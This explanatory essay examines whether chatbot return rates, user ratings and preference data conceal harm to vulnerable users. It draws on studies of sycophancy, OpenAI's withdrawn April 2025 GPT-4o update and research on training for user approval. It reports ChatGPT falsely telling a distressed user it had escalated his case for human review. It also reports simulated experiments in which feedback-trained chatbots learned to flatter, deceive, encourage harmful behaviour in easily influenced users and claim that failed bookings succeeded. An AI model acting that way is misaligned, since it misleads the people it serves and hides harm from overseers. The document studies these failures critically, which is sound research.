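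Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a company could separate the pull of impulse from the pull of value using only when people visited and what they saw. One condition is that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before. A companion chatbot that greets someone by saying how much it missed them would violate that condition. The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Their results show that the method works if impulse fades faster than value, but they don't show whether impulse actually fades faster.

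Some evidence for that assumption comes from social media. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on public evidence and a workshop with participants from seven large platforms. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its filters against low-quality posts, especially clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed fewer videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

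In both cases people lost interest in poor content, as Agarwal and colleagues assume, but doing so took them much longer than a typical test lasts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks. A return rate may therefore measure mostly impulse over two weeks but could be informative over two years.

Other companies have gone further and trained their systems to bring people back. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) describe a method developed with the Chinese video company Kuaishou in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*. The method uses how often people return as an overall estimate of their satisfaction with their last session, and rewards the system for recommendations that lead to returns. The researchers argue that addictive content attracts people at first but soon loses its appeal.

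### When returning stops being a good sign

The social-media experiments measured activity rather than benefit. People who returned to a feed with less clickbait probably preferred it, but nobody showed that it made their lives better. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to a feed typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little for most experiments to detect. They also found strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted engagement increases retention, although many of the platforms' staff had found that engaging posts tended to be lower quality. Retention can therefore rise because a feed gets better or because it gets harder to resist.

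Clickbait is also an easy case, like the crashing program and the unhelpful voice assistant, because the reader is disappointed within seconds and knows which link caused it. But the harms that chatbot users are most likely to miss violate the assumptions behind return rates in several ways.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model depends on people having an accurate idea of what they gain from a platform. Someone convinced by a chatbot of a false theory of physics overestimates the value of talking to it. Their forward-looking side mistakenly decides, after careful thought, to return. Because that decision isn't impulsive, a method that separates impulse from value would class the visit as valuable.

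The impulsive pull may also not fade. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, in which people may keep coming back regardless of their experience. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some reason to worry about this with chatbots, because some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. But a month of ratings is too short to tell whether the pull lasts for years.

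A chatbot could also make people's alternatives worse, though Kleinberg and colleagues keep W, the value of time spent elsewhere, fixed. In the last row of the table above, the person stays away because nine items would bring 8 units of value and take time worth 9 elsewhere. If they drifted away from their friends and W fell from 1 to 0.5, the same items would still bring 8 units, but the time would be worth only 4.5 elsewhere. It would then make sense for them to visit, and the company would see them as a loyal user.

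The return rate is the same whether the chatbot harmed this person or helped them. Which one happened depends on why their alternatives got worse. If the chatbot drew them away from their friends, it made them worse off, since they now get 8 units from an evening that used to be worth 9. If they lost their friends by moving to a new city, the chatbot is helping.

A user's departure is just as hard to interpret. Someone who used a chatbot to get through a divorce, then felt better and stopped, looks the same in the log as a harmed user who quit. OpenAI wants people to solve their problem and then "get back to" their lives, and some who do will lower its return rate. A company that tried to maximise its return rate would have a reason to prefer users whose problems persist.

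OpenAI came to regret its sycophantic April 2025 update, but people who tried it before its release were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The test did not establish whether returning harmed those people, but the company did not learn of the flattery from the higher return rate.

Returning to a chatbot is a reasonable sign of benefit when people can judge what it does for them, have other good options, and would lose interest if it stopped being useful. These conditions probably hold for someone who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets, but they may not hold for someone who has come to depend on it or who believes a delusion it has encouraged.

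OpenAI's return rate averages over both sorts of user, and nearly all its users could be of the first sort. If all 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania had quit in the same week, ChatGPT would have lost 0.07% of its weekly users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff about a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A company aiming for that much growth could easily have missed the loss of the whole group, so its overall return rate would have given it little warning even if everyone in the group had been harmed.

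## How does the distortion enter ratings and preference data?

A company can ask people whether they liked a reply instead of inferring satisfaction from visits. But only people who still use the chatbot and choose to answer will give ratings, and they can judge only how the reply seems to them at the time. Ratings can therefore miss harm to users who have quit, who ignore the rating buttons, or who press thumbs up on a reply that harms them.

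### A vote between two replies

Take the invented chatbot that keeps its harmed users. It harmed 100 of the 1,000 people who started using it, and after six months the harmed users who remain send 38% of the messages. Suppose the company now answers each message with two replies, one flattering and one candid, and asks which the user prefers. Harmed users choose the flattering reply 90% of the time and unharmed users 40% of the time. If harmed users cast a share h of the votes, the flattering reply gets

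0.9h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.4 + 0.5h

so it wins whenever harmed users cast more than 20% of the votes.

| What the company counts | Harmed users' share of votes | Votes for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| One vote from each person who ever started | 10% | 45% |
| One vote from each person still using it | 13% | 47% |
| One vote for each message | 38% | 59% |
| One vote for each message, if harmed users rate twice as often as others | 55% | 68% |
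| One vote for each message, if unharmed users rate three times as often as others | 17% | 49% |

Most of the people who tried this chatbot preferred candour, and so do most of those who still use it. Flattery wins only when each message counts as one vote, because heavy users then get more votes. Under the standard formula, a preference model trained only on those votes would score the flattering reply 0.36 points above the candid one. Trained instead on one vote from each of the original 1,000 people, it would score the flattering reply 0.20 points below the candid one.

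As with the usage log, most of the skew comes from heavy use. Flattery would get 55% of the vote on the first day, and six months of unequal quitting would add only four points. If the harmed users had used the chatbot lightly and left quickly, as in the other version of the example, flattery would have got 40%.

The result also depends on harmed users liking flattery more than other people do. If both groups liked it equally, it would not matter who stayed or how much they wrote. If most unharmed users liked flattery too, the ratings would reward it however the company counted them, even if nobody ever quit. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that they do, since people in general rated agreeable replies more highly, whatever their personality.

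### Who presses the button

Users rarely rate chatbot replies. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, the developers sent about 36,000 messages and used the thumbs buttons on about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%.

The researchers also had a language model judge the tone of the developers' messages, and it rated about 7% negative and 1% positive. This makes sense for a coding tool, because pointing out a mistake may lead to a better answer, while saying thank you doesn't.

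Dissatisfied people can therefore be over-represented in feedback, which is the opposite of the bias this hypothesis predicts. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites an extreme case. Only 34% of the ratings for one company's system were positive. Nobody asked the users who left no rating, but a statistical correction estimated that 83% of all answers were satisfactory. If both figures are right, people who got a bad answer were about nine times as likely to rate it as people who got a good one.

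On Anthropic's chatbot Claude, by contrast, about 80% of ratings are thumbs up. Dissatisfied users could still be over-represented among them. If 95% of Claude's answers satisfied people, an 80% approval rate would mean that dissatisfied users were nearly five times as likely to rate. A company can't tell from the approval rate which group is over-represented unless it knows how the users who didn't rate felt.

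Complaints from dissatisfied users could cancel out the effect of harmed users' heavy use. In the last row of the table, flattery annoys unharmed users enough that they rate three times as often, and flattery narrowly loses. Neither the Google study nor the Cisco study by Morandi and Viswanathan separated harmed users from others, so it is unclear which row is closest to reality.

Users can also be harmed without being dissatisfied. A developer whose program crashes has a reason to press thumbs down, but someone whose chatbot has just agreed that the neighbours are spying on them may be grateful. As with quitting, the company can therefore get many warnings about crashes but few about delusions.

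The unhappy developers were also somewhat more likely to leave. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of each developer's messages over four weeks with whether that person used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was weak (0.15), and slow or busy weeks could explain some of it. But it fits the pattern for voice assistants, where failures discourage some of the users who notice them.

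### What raters approve of

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the largest study of what chatbot users approve of. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might agree that a user's family was conspiring against them, call their partner a narcissist, or write a break-up message that the user sent unchanged.

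Severe cases were rare in the 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 that the researchers classified using Claude itself. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and about one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried this risk. When the researchers included moderate risks of all three kinds, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

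These figures are approximate. More than 95% of Claude's labels were within one level of a human's label, but the scale had only four levels, so a conversation labeled "moderate" could easily have been mild.

The researchers also examined a second dataset of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions all had higher approval rates than the average of 79.8%. The pattern held across subject areas, so it does not arise just because people rate personal advice more kindly than code.

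Some users visibly acted on what Claude told them or adopted a false belief. Those who adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings. They thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Some cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of what they now believed, and most showed no regret.

Approval was much lower when users had acted against their own values or made judgements that were not really theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. A typical comment was "It wasn't me." The low ratings partly reflect the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the users' regret. Even so, they suggest that people will mark a chatbot down for harm once they see it. But someone who regrets a message days after sending it is unlikely to go back and change a rating.

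The study cannot show that people liked these conversations because of the risk. It matched each rating to a whole conversation, so a user who got 30 flattering replies and one good recipe may have been rating the recipe. Users also didn't see an alternative, and they might have rated a more careful reply even more highly.

The ratings also come only from people who stayed and chose to rate. If Claude's agreement disturbed some users so much that they quit without rating, their disapproval is missing and the approval rate is too high. The researchers examined conversations one at a time and did not follow individuals, so they could not check whether this happened.

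### Why vulnerable people appear more often in the ratings

The share of rated conversations that carried a risk of distortion grew over the 14 months, rising sharply around June 2025. Signs of vulnerability increased most. By November 2025, about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major disruption in the user's life.

*Who's in Charge?* offers three explanations for the rise in vulnerability. People's lives may have become harder, although the researchers doubt this would produce such a steady trend. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Or the people who give ratings may have changed, so that more of them are vulnerable.

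In the last explanation, vulnerable people's share of the ratings rises without any of them changing their behaviour. Suppose 10,000 people each rate a conversation every month, including 300 who are vulnerable and 4,000 who are complaining about broken code. If the model improves and half of those complaining stop submitting ratings, the same 300 people make up 3.75% of the ratings instead of 3%.

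Claude's approval rate, which rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, gives a rough idea of how large this effect might be. If the whole rise came from people having fewer bad answers to complain about, the total number of ratings would have fallen by about 9%, and every other group's share would have grown by about a tenth. That is probably too little to explain what the researchers call a substantial increase. But satisfied programmers may also have stopped rating, which would have reduced the total further without raising the approval rate.

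Programmers' share of the ratings fell, while the share about subjects such as mental health and relationships grew. This shift can't fully explain the increase in signs of risk, because they also became more common within those personal subjects. The increase began around the time Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, but it built up over several months, so a change in the model's behaviour is unlikely to account for all of it.

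Unequal quitting could also have contributed. If vulnerable users stayed with Claude while others quit, they would make up a growing share of the people available to rate it. To test this, Anthropic would need to check whether the vulnerable raters of late 2025 were new users or had been using Claude for a year.

The study also compared each subject's monthly popularity with how risky its conversations were. For mental health the correlation was 0.92. Both figures rose over the same period, and two things that rise together will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other, so the correlation doesn't show that people were drawn to riskier conversations.

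### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a company relies on such ratings. The company had built many versions of the model that spring and tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores on a small share of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily.

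OpenAI then had staff talk to the model, HH, and judge how it felt to use, which the company calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some had been more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI did not require new models to pass a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The company trusted favourable numbers over a few people's impressions.

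OpenAI began releasing HH, a new version of ChatGPT's model, on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, users were complaining loudly that ChatGPT called them geniuses and approved of absurd ideas. When one user asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the plan "has potential". That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

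OpenAI traced part of the problem to the thumbs ratings it had used in training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its staff concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company had found the ratings useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Even if that is true, a thumbs-up doesn't necessarily mean that something went right. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

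The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a company, since ratings helped train the flattering model and users' preferences then helped select it. It provides little evidence about attrition, because OpenAI has not published who gave the ratings and nothing suggests that harmed users had stayed while others left. The model may have become flattering simply because ordinary users like praise.

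### Complaints worked, up to a point

User complaints exposed ChatGPT's flattery in a weekend, after the company's metrics had failed to. The users who complained had noticed the flattery, knew that it came from ChatGPT and could post a ridiculous example publicly. Most of them were probably not the people it harmed most, because someone who believed the praise would have seen no reason to complain.

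The complaints also led OpenAI to correct only the easily visible part of the problem. The version it restored, called GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman said that it too was sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that during that spring and summer, ChatGPT kept agreeing with some users who came back for hours every day, with devastating results. Although GG's flattery worried Altman, it apparently wasn't strong enough to cause a second public outcry.

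### Campaigns for warmer models

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at recognising mental-health problems. Public pressure still favoured the older model. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. Those accounts equal fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, although others may have complained elsewhere or agreed silently. As with message weighting, a company that counted posts would give most of the weight to its most persistent critics.

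About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common reason, given in 37% of them, was trust, emotional support or an existing relationship with the model. Only 2% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about switching to something else. Other posts complained about safeguards. From September 2025, OpenAI could move an emotional conversation to a different model partway through, whatever model the user had chosen, and about 8% of posts were mainly about changes like this.

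Many of the campaigners' reasons had nothing to do with dependence. In 31% of the posts that gave a reason, people said they preferred GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies, and in 29% they objected to OpenAI taking away their choice. Some may have been right that GPT-5 was a worse creative partner. Lai also cautions that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

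Still, some of the people who objected were struggling. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the month before and the month after each of two unpopular updates, the GPT-5 release and Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums and from 13% to 38% in Replika's. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, 15% in the ChatGPT forums and 20% in Replika's also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

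Such complaints are hard to interpret because they could come from people the old chatbot had harmed or from people it had been helping through a bad time. Taking it away suddenly could also hurt the people it had already harmed. A company that only counted complaints would conclude that the old version was better for these users.

According to OpenAI (2026), feedback from some of its paying users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies were. Competitors, as well as critics, were pushing the company towards warmth. When Nick Turley set the growth goal for ChatGPT in October 2025, he also warned staff of intense competition and wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users.

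A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. Letting people choose a style helps those who dislike warmth avoid it, but it also lets people who are becoming dependent choose the version they find hardest to leave. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that attachment itself is a safety concern, because a model good at responding to emotion can lead its users to fight its retirement.

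The campaign did not stop OpenAI, which retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate how many people wanted it, since they had to select it deliberately. Supporters were still campaigning in October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), and had begun to ask OpenAI to publish the model so that others could run it. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that a month later users were calling that model's retirement "painful" and complaining that its replacement was inferior.

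### A harmed user who tried to report it

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, did nearly everything a harmed user would have to do for a system to correct itself. For almost a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. He eventually realised this was false, blamed the chatbot and tried to warn OpenAI.

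*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened next. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, had Brooks's permission to read his conversations and read more than a million words of them. Brooks told ChatGPT that someone needed to report the problem to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and when he questioned this, it insisted that it had raised an alert itself. Hours later it told him that the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

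None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot request a human review, and it cannot see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks was sceptical enough to keep trying, but a more trusting user would have had no reason to contact anyone else. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, and who later died.

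Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, offering his transcripts and describing a severe psychological impact. He received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he objected, he got general advice about the chatbot's errors and a suggestion to press thumbs down on bad replies. He sent more evidence and got another reply that didn't address the details.

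The suggestion to use the thumbs button shows how much a rating leaves out. A thumbs down would have recorded that Brooks disliked one reply, but not that the conversation had lasted for weeks or that he had earlier believed what ChatGPT told him. If he had pressed thumbs up while he still believed it, those ratings would have counted in the chatbot's favour.

This one case can't show how often reports go astray. Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of messages and that its support staff are often not equipped to deal with people in crisis. But a company that gets few reports of serious harm should first check whether such reports can reach anyone able to act on them.

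### Can paid raters avoid these problems?

Companies also pay people to compare replies, and their judgements can form part of the preference data. Paid raters work through assigned examples whether or not they find them interesting, so the results don't depend on who chooses to press a feedback button. The company can also decide how many examples each person rates, which stops a few people from dominating the data. Paid raters may leave their jobs, but rarely because the chatbot has harmed them.

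Paid raters may also judge some replies more accurately than the users who receive them. If someone writes that their colleagues are plotting against them, a rater who does not share the suspicion can see that the chatbot should not confirm it. In the example at the start of this section, raters who resembled the original 1,000 people would reject the flattering reply.

A paid rater doesn't face the consequences of the advice. Suppose someone asks what to say to a sister who has upset them. One reply contains an angry message that is ready to send, and the other asks what they want from the relationship. The rater may reasonably find the first more helpful. If the user sends the message and the sister stops answering the phone, the user learns that it didn't help, but by then the rater has moved on to another example. *Who's in Charge?* makes the general point that most preference data record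 short-term preferences, so training on them may not serve people's long-term interests.

Dependence is even harder to judge from a single reply. A warm, attentive reply to a lonely person can be exactly right on the first evening, but similar replies every evening for six months may do harm if the person stops calling friends. A rater who sees only one of those replies has no reason to mark it down.

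Experienced staff can catch some things that users and ordinary raters miss. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which had spent years shaping ChatGPT's tone, could tell that the new version, HH, was different. But the team could not have known how a year of talking to it would affect someone. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, so by the time a slow harm became visible, the version that started it would probably have been replaced.

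## Can training on this feedback increase the harm?

Training on users' feedback could make a small harm grow. Suppose a chatbot flatters people, and the users it harms enjoy the flattery and stay. Those users then supply a larger share of the ratings and conversations. The company trains the next version on these data, so the chatbot becomes more flattering and a larger share of the people it harms stay. Experiments support some of these steps, but researchers tested them separately and mostly with simulated users.

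### When badly served users leave

An earlier theory describes a similar loop in products that people quit when they work badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, considered systems such as speech recognisers, which make more mistakes with some accents. People who get many mistakes tend to leave, and the company then retrains the system on data from those who stayed. For each group,

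users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

The share who stay falls as the group's error rises.

One of their examples has two groups of equal size. The right answer is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, but the model has to give everyone the same number. Each user's error is the squared distance from their right answer, and the share who stay each round is e^(−error). Training picks the number with the lowest average error, which is 0 while the groups are equal. Everyone then has an error of 1, and 37% of each group stay. If 1,000 people join each group every round, both groups settle at about 1,582 users.

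This balance is unstable. If the +1 group gains a few users by chance, the best average answer moves slightly towards +1. That group's error falls and the other's rises, so the gap between the groups grows by about 10% in the next round. Eventually the model answers +1 to everybody. The −1 group then has an error of 4, and only 2% of its users stay. It shrinks to about 1,019 users, nearly all of them newcomers.

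Quitting protects the people who leave, but it also removes their influence on the product, which then serves the next newcomers even worse.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested part of this theory with an autocomplete tool. They asked 1,000 online workers to use it to copy out tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, then say whether they would keep using it. The researchers fed the answers into a simulation of many rounds. About 70% of African-American English users stayed under ordinary training, compared with 85% under a method that protects the worst-served users. These figures are based on workers' stated intentions after one session.

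Why people leave also matters. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that a company can treat two groups equally by some reasonable measure and still widen the gap between them if that measure doesn't capture what makes people leave.

### When harmed users stay

In this theory, the errors that hurt users also drive them away. Harmed chatbot users may instead stay and approve of the replies that harm them. The feedback loop that increases harm requires both. If harmed users stayed but gave harmful replies low ratings, those ratings would gain weight in training, which would tend to correct the problem.

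| | Harmed users rate harmful replies badly | Harmed users rate harmful replies well |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed users leave | Their complaints disappear, so the harm can grow | Their approval disappears, so the harm tends to shrink |
| Harmed users stay | Their complaints gain weight, so the harm tends to shrink | Their approval gains weight, so the harm can grow |

Hashimoto and colleagues' theory is in the top left of the table, and the chatbot loop is in the bottom right.

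The invented chatbot from earlier shows how this could work. As before, 900 ordinary and 100 vulnerable people join each month, and 10% of the ordinary users quit. Vulnerable users send four times as many messages as ordinary users and prefer the flattering reply 90% of the time, compared with 40%. Suppose also that vulnerable users quit much faster when the chatbot is candid and that each message counts as one vote.

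| Once the numbers settle | Candid version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users who quit each month | 25% | 5% |
| Number of vulnerable users | 400 | 2,000 |
| Their share of messages | 15% | 47% |
| Votes for the flattering reply | 48% | 64% |

Each version wins the vote among its own users, so a company would keep whichever version it started with, candid or flattering, even though the same kinds of people join both.

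A temporary mistake could therefore become permanent. If the maker of the candid chatbot released the flattering version for two months, the number of vulnerable users would rise from 400 to 556, and the flattering version would still narrowly lose the vote. After three months the number would be 628, and the flattering version would win with 51%.

### What makes the loop grow or fade

For the loop to work, more flattery has to make vulnerable users stay longer or write more, and this has to increase their share of the feedback. Training on that feedback then has to make the chatbot even more flattering.

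The links can also be too weak for the harm to keep growing. Suppose each increase in flattery leads, after one round of training, to a further increase g times as large. The total is then

first increase × (1 + g + g² + …) = first increase ÷ (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. If g is 0.5, the loop doubles the original increase and then stops. If g is 1 or more, flattery keeps increasing until something else limits it, such as having no more vulnerable users to retain. In the example with answers of +1 and −1, g is about 1.1, which is why the gap widens. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate g for a real chatbot.

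The loop could be weaker if vulnerable users tire of flattery, rarely rate replies, or want the same replies as everyone else. A company could also weaken it by giving each user one vote. In the example, only 18% of the votes for the flattering version would then come from vulnerable users, and that version would narrowly lose.

Many of the ChatGPT users in Noshin and colleagues' study found flattery irritating rather than harmful, mainly because it wasted their time. "Just answer the damn question directly," one wrote. Such users weaken the feedback loop if they stay and press thumbs down, but strengthen it if they leave. If 15% of the ordinary users quit the flattering version each month instead of 10%, vulnerable users would send 57% of the messages instead of 47%.

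### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tested the effects of training a chatbot to win users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured approval by the heart emoji that people can add to Meta AI's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies got one, often in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

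In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained hardest for hearts got 28% more than the version trained without this reward. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its replies became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version trained less strongly for hearts got 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

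This is good evidence that training can make a chatbot more pleasing to the users who react to it, especially in emotional conversations. It does not show that the training harmed anyone, or that people who gave hearts stayed longer as a result. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but that may be because they liked the chatbot more from the start.

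Training for approval does not always keep people talking, although we would expect it to, given the loop. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot also learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, used a wider range of signals. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what users would do after each reply, such as agree, complain, gain an insight or come back within a few days. In simulated conversations, the researchers generated four replies at a time and kept the one with the best predicted result.

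Choosing replies only for their effect on whether users return worked poorly, because a single reply has little visible effect on whether someone comes back days later. Choosing replies that users would agree with worked much better, achieving 95% of the gain in predicted return that the researchers got by combining 26 signals. But the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. The researchers think these users were revealing less rather than feeling better. A company that looked only at return rates and signs of distress could have mistaken this for an improvement.

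Slingshot released a version trained on the combination instead. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share returning after seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the existing version. Users also expressed more appreciation, agreement and insight. The researchers, most of whom work for Slingshot, did not measure whether users' symptoms improved. They argue that people must return to benefit, and that those who use Ash more tend to improve more, but the link between use and improvement is a correlation.

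### A few vulnerable users may be enough

The invented chatbot gives everyone the same kind of reply, so flattery wins only if vulnerable users cast more than 20% of the votes. A real chatbot can reply differently to different people, so it could learn to flatter only the users who reward flattery, even if they are a small minority.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

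They used four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for things like drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as starting to smoke, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
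- In political discussions, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by adding users who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the smallest share reported, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The written backgrounds of the easily influenced users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the effect did not rely on this wording.

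If real chatbots learn in the same way, training could harm vulnerable users even if their share of the data did not grow, as long as they stayed long enough to give feedback. The experiment did not test whether they would stay, because the researchers set the share of easily influenced users and no user could quit.

Biased feedback might also affect a chatbot's behaviour in other situations. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations in 50 therapy scenarios, such as a recovering alcoholic who badly wants to drink. Some users wanted help to resist, while "biased" users wanted approval. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the conversations that users rated highest, then tested it separately for deception.

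| Share of biased users | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% |
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

The result for 10% biased users is weak evidence. The percentages imply that the test had fewer than 200 questions, so the rise from 27.9% to 30.5% amounts to about four more deceptive answers. The rate was also lower with 20% biased users than with 10%. The results for 50% and 100% are more convincing, but few real chatbots would have so many biased users.

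Both experiments used small models that are now old. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to one model. Newer models might be less affected by such training, or they might be better at identifying which users will reward bad advice.

### A test of a real preference model

*Who's in Charge?* gives a reason to doubt that the effect is strong in practice. Besides studying users' ratings, the researchers tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

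They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a chatbot might distort someone's beliefs or make a personal decision for them, and kept the 360 most likely to produce such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote up to 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. If the preference model favoured harmful replies, it would pick them more often when it had more replies to choose from.

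Harmful replies did not become much more common or much rarer as the preference model was given more replies to choose from. The model apparently did not share the bias in Claude users' thumbs ratings, which were higher for conversations that risked distorting beliefs or decisions, but it also did little to protect users. For comparison, the researchers simulated a preference model that always avoided harmful replies when it could. With that model, harmful replies became much rarer as the number of options grew.

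The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge which replies were harmful, and found that it sometimes labeled replies differently even when they looked equivalent. This noise could hide a modest preference for or against harmful replies. The 360 conversations were also artificial, and the preference model scored single replies, so the test could not detect a preference for behavior that becomes harmful only after months.

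Picking the best of 32 replies also puts weaker pressure on a chatbot than training does. When Zhu and colleagues used their 26-signal reward to choose between replies, the chatbot behaved well. But when they trained a model directly on the same reward, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words without becoming more useful, and simulated users disengaged more often.

Other preference data suggest that people's liking for agreement varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people compared replies. In two of them, people chose the more agreeable reply about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In the third, which sampled people across five countries to study diverse values, the difference was only 1.5 points. Much of this preference was harmless, because people often favoured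 agreement when the user was right.

The datasets showed different preferences in cases where agreement could do harm. When users made unjustified moral claims or claims about other people, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points. In the five-country dataset, people slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether training on people's preferences rewards flattery therefore depends partly on whom a company asks and what it asks them to judge.

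### From simulations to released chatbots

The simulated users in these experiments gave much clearer signals than real people do. Other models played these users, followed instructions about what to reward, and rated a far larger share of replies than the 0.1% that got a heart from Meta's users. Real vulnerable users may also disagree with one another or change their minds. Williams and colleagues did not test real users because repeated trials would be costly and possibly unethical.

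A large service could still collect many ratings from a small group. If a chatbot sends 100 million replies a day, and 2% of users receive 2% of those replies, that group gets 2 million replies. If they rate 0.1% of them, they supply 2,000 ratings a day.

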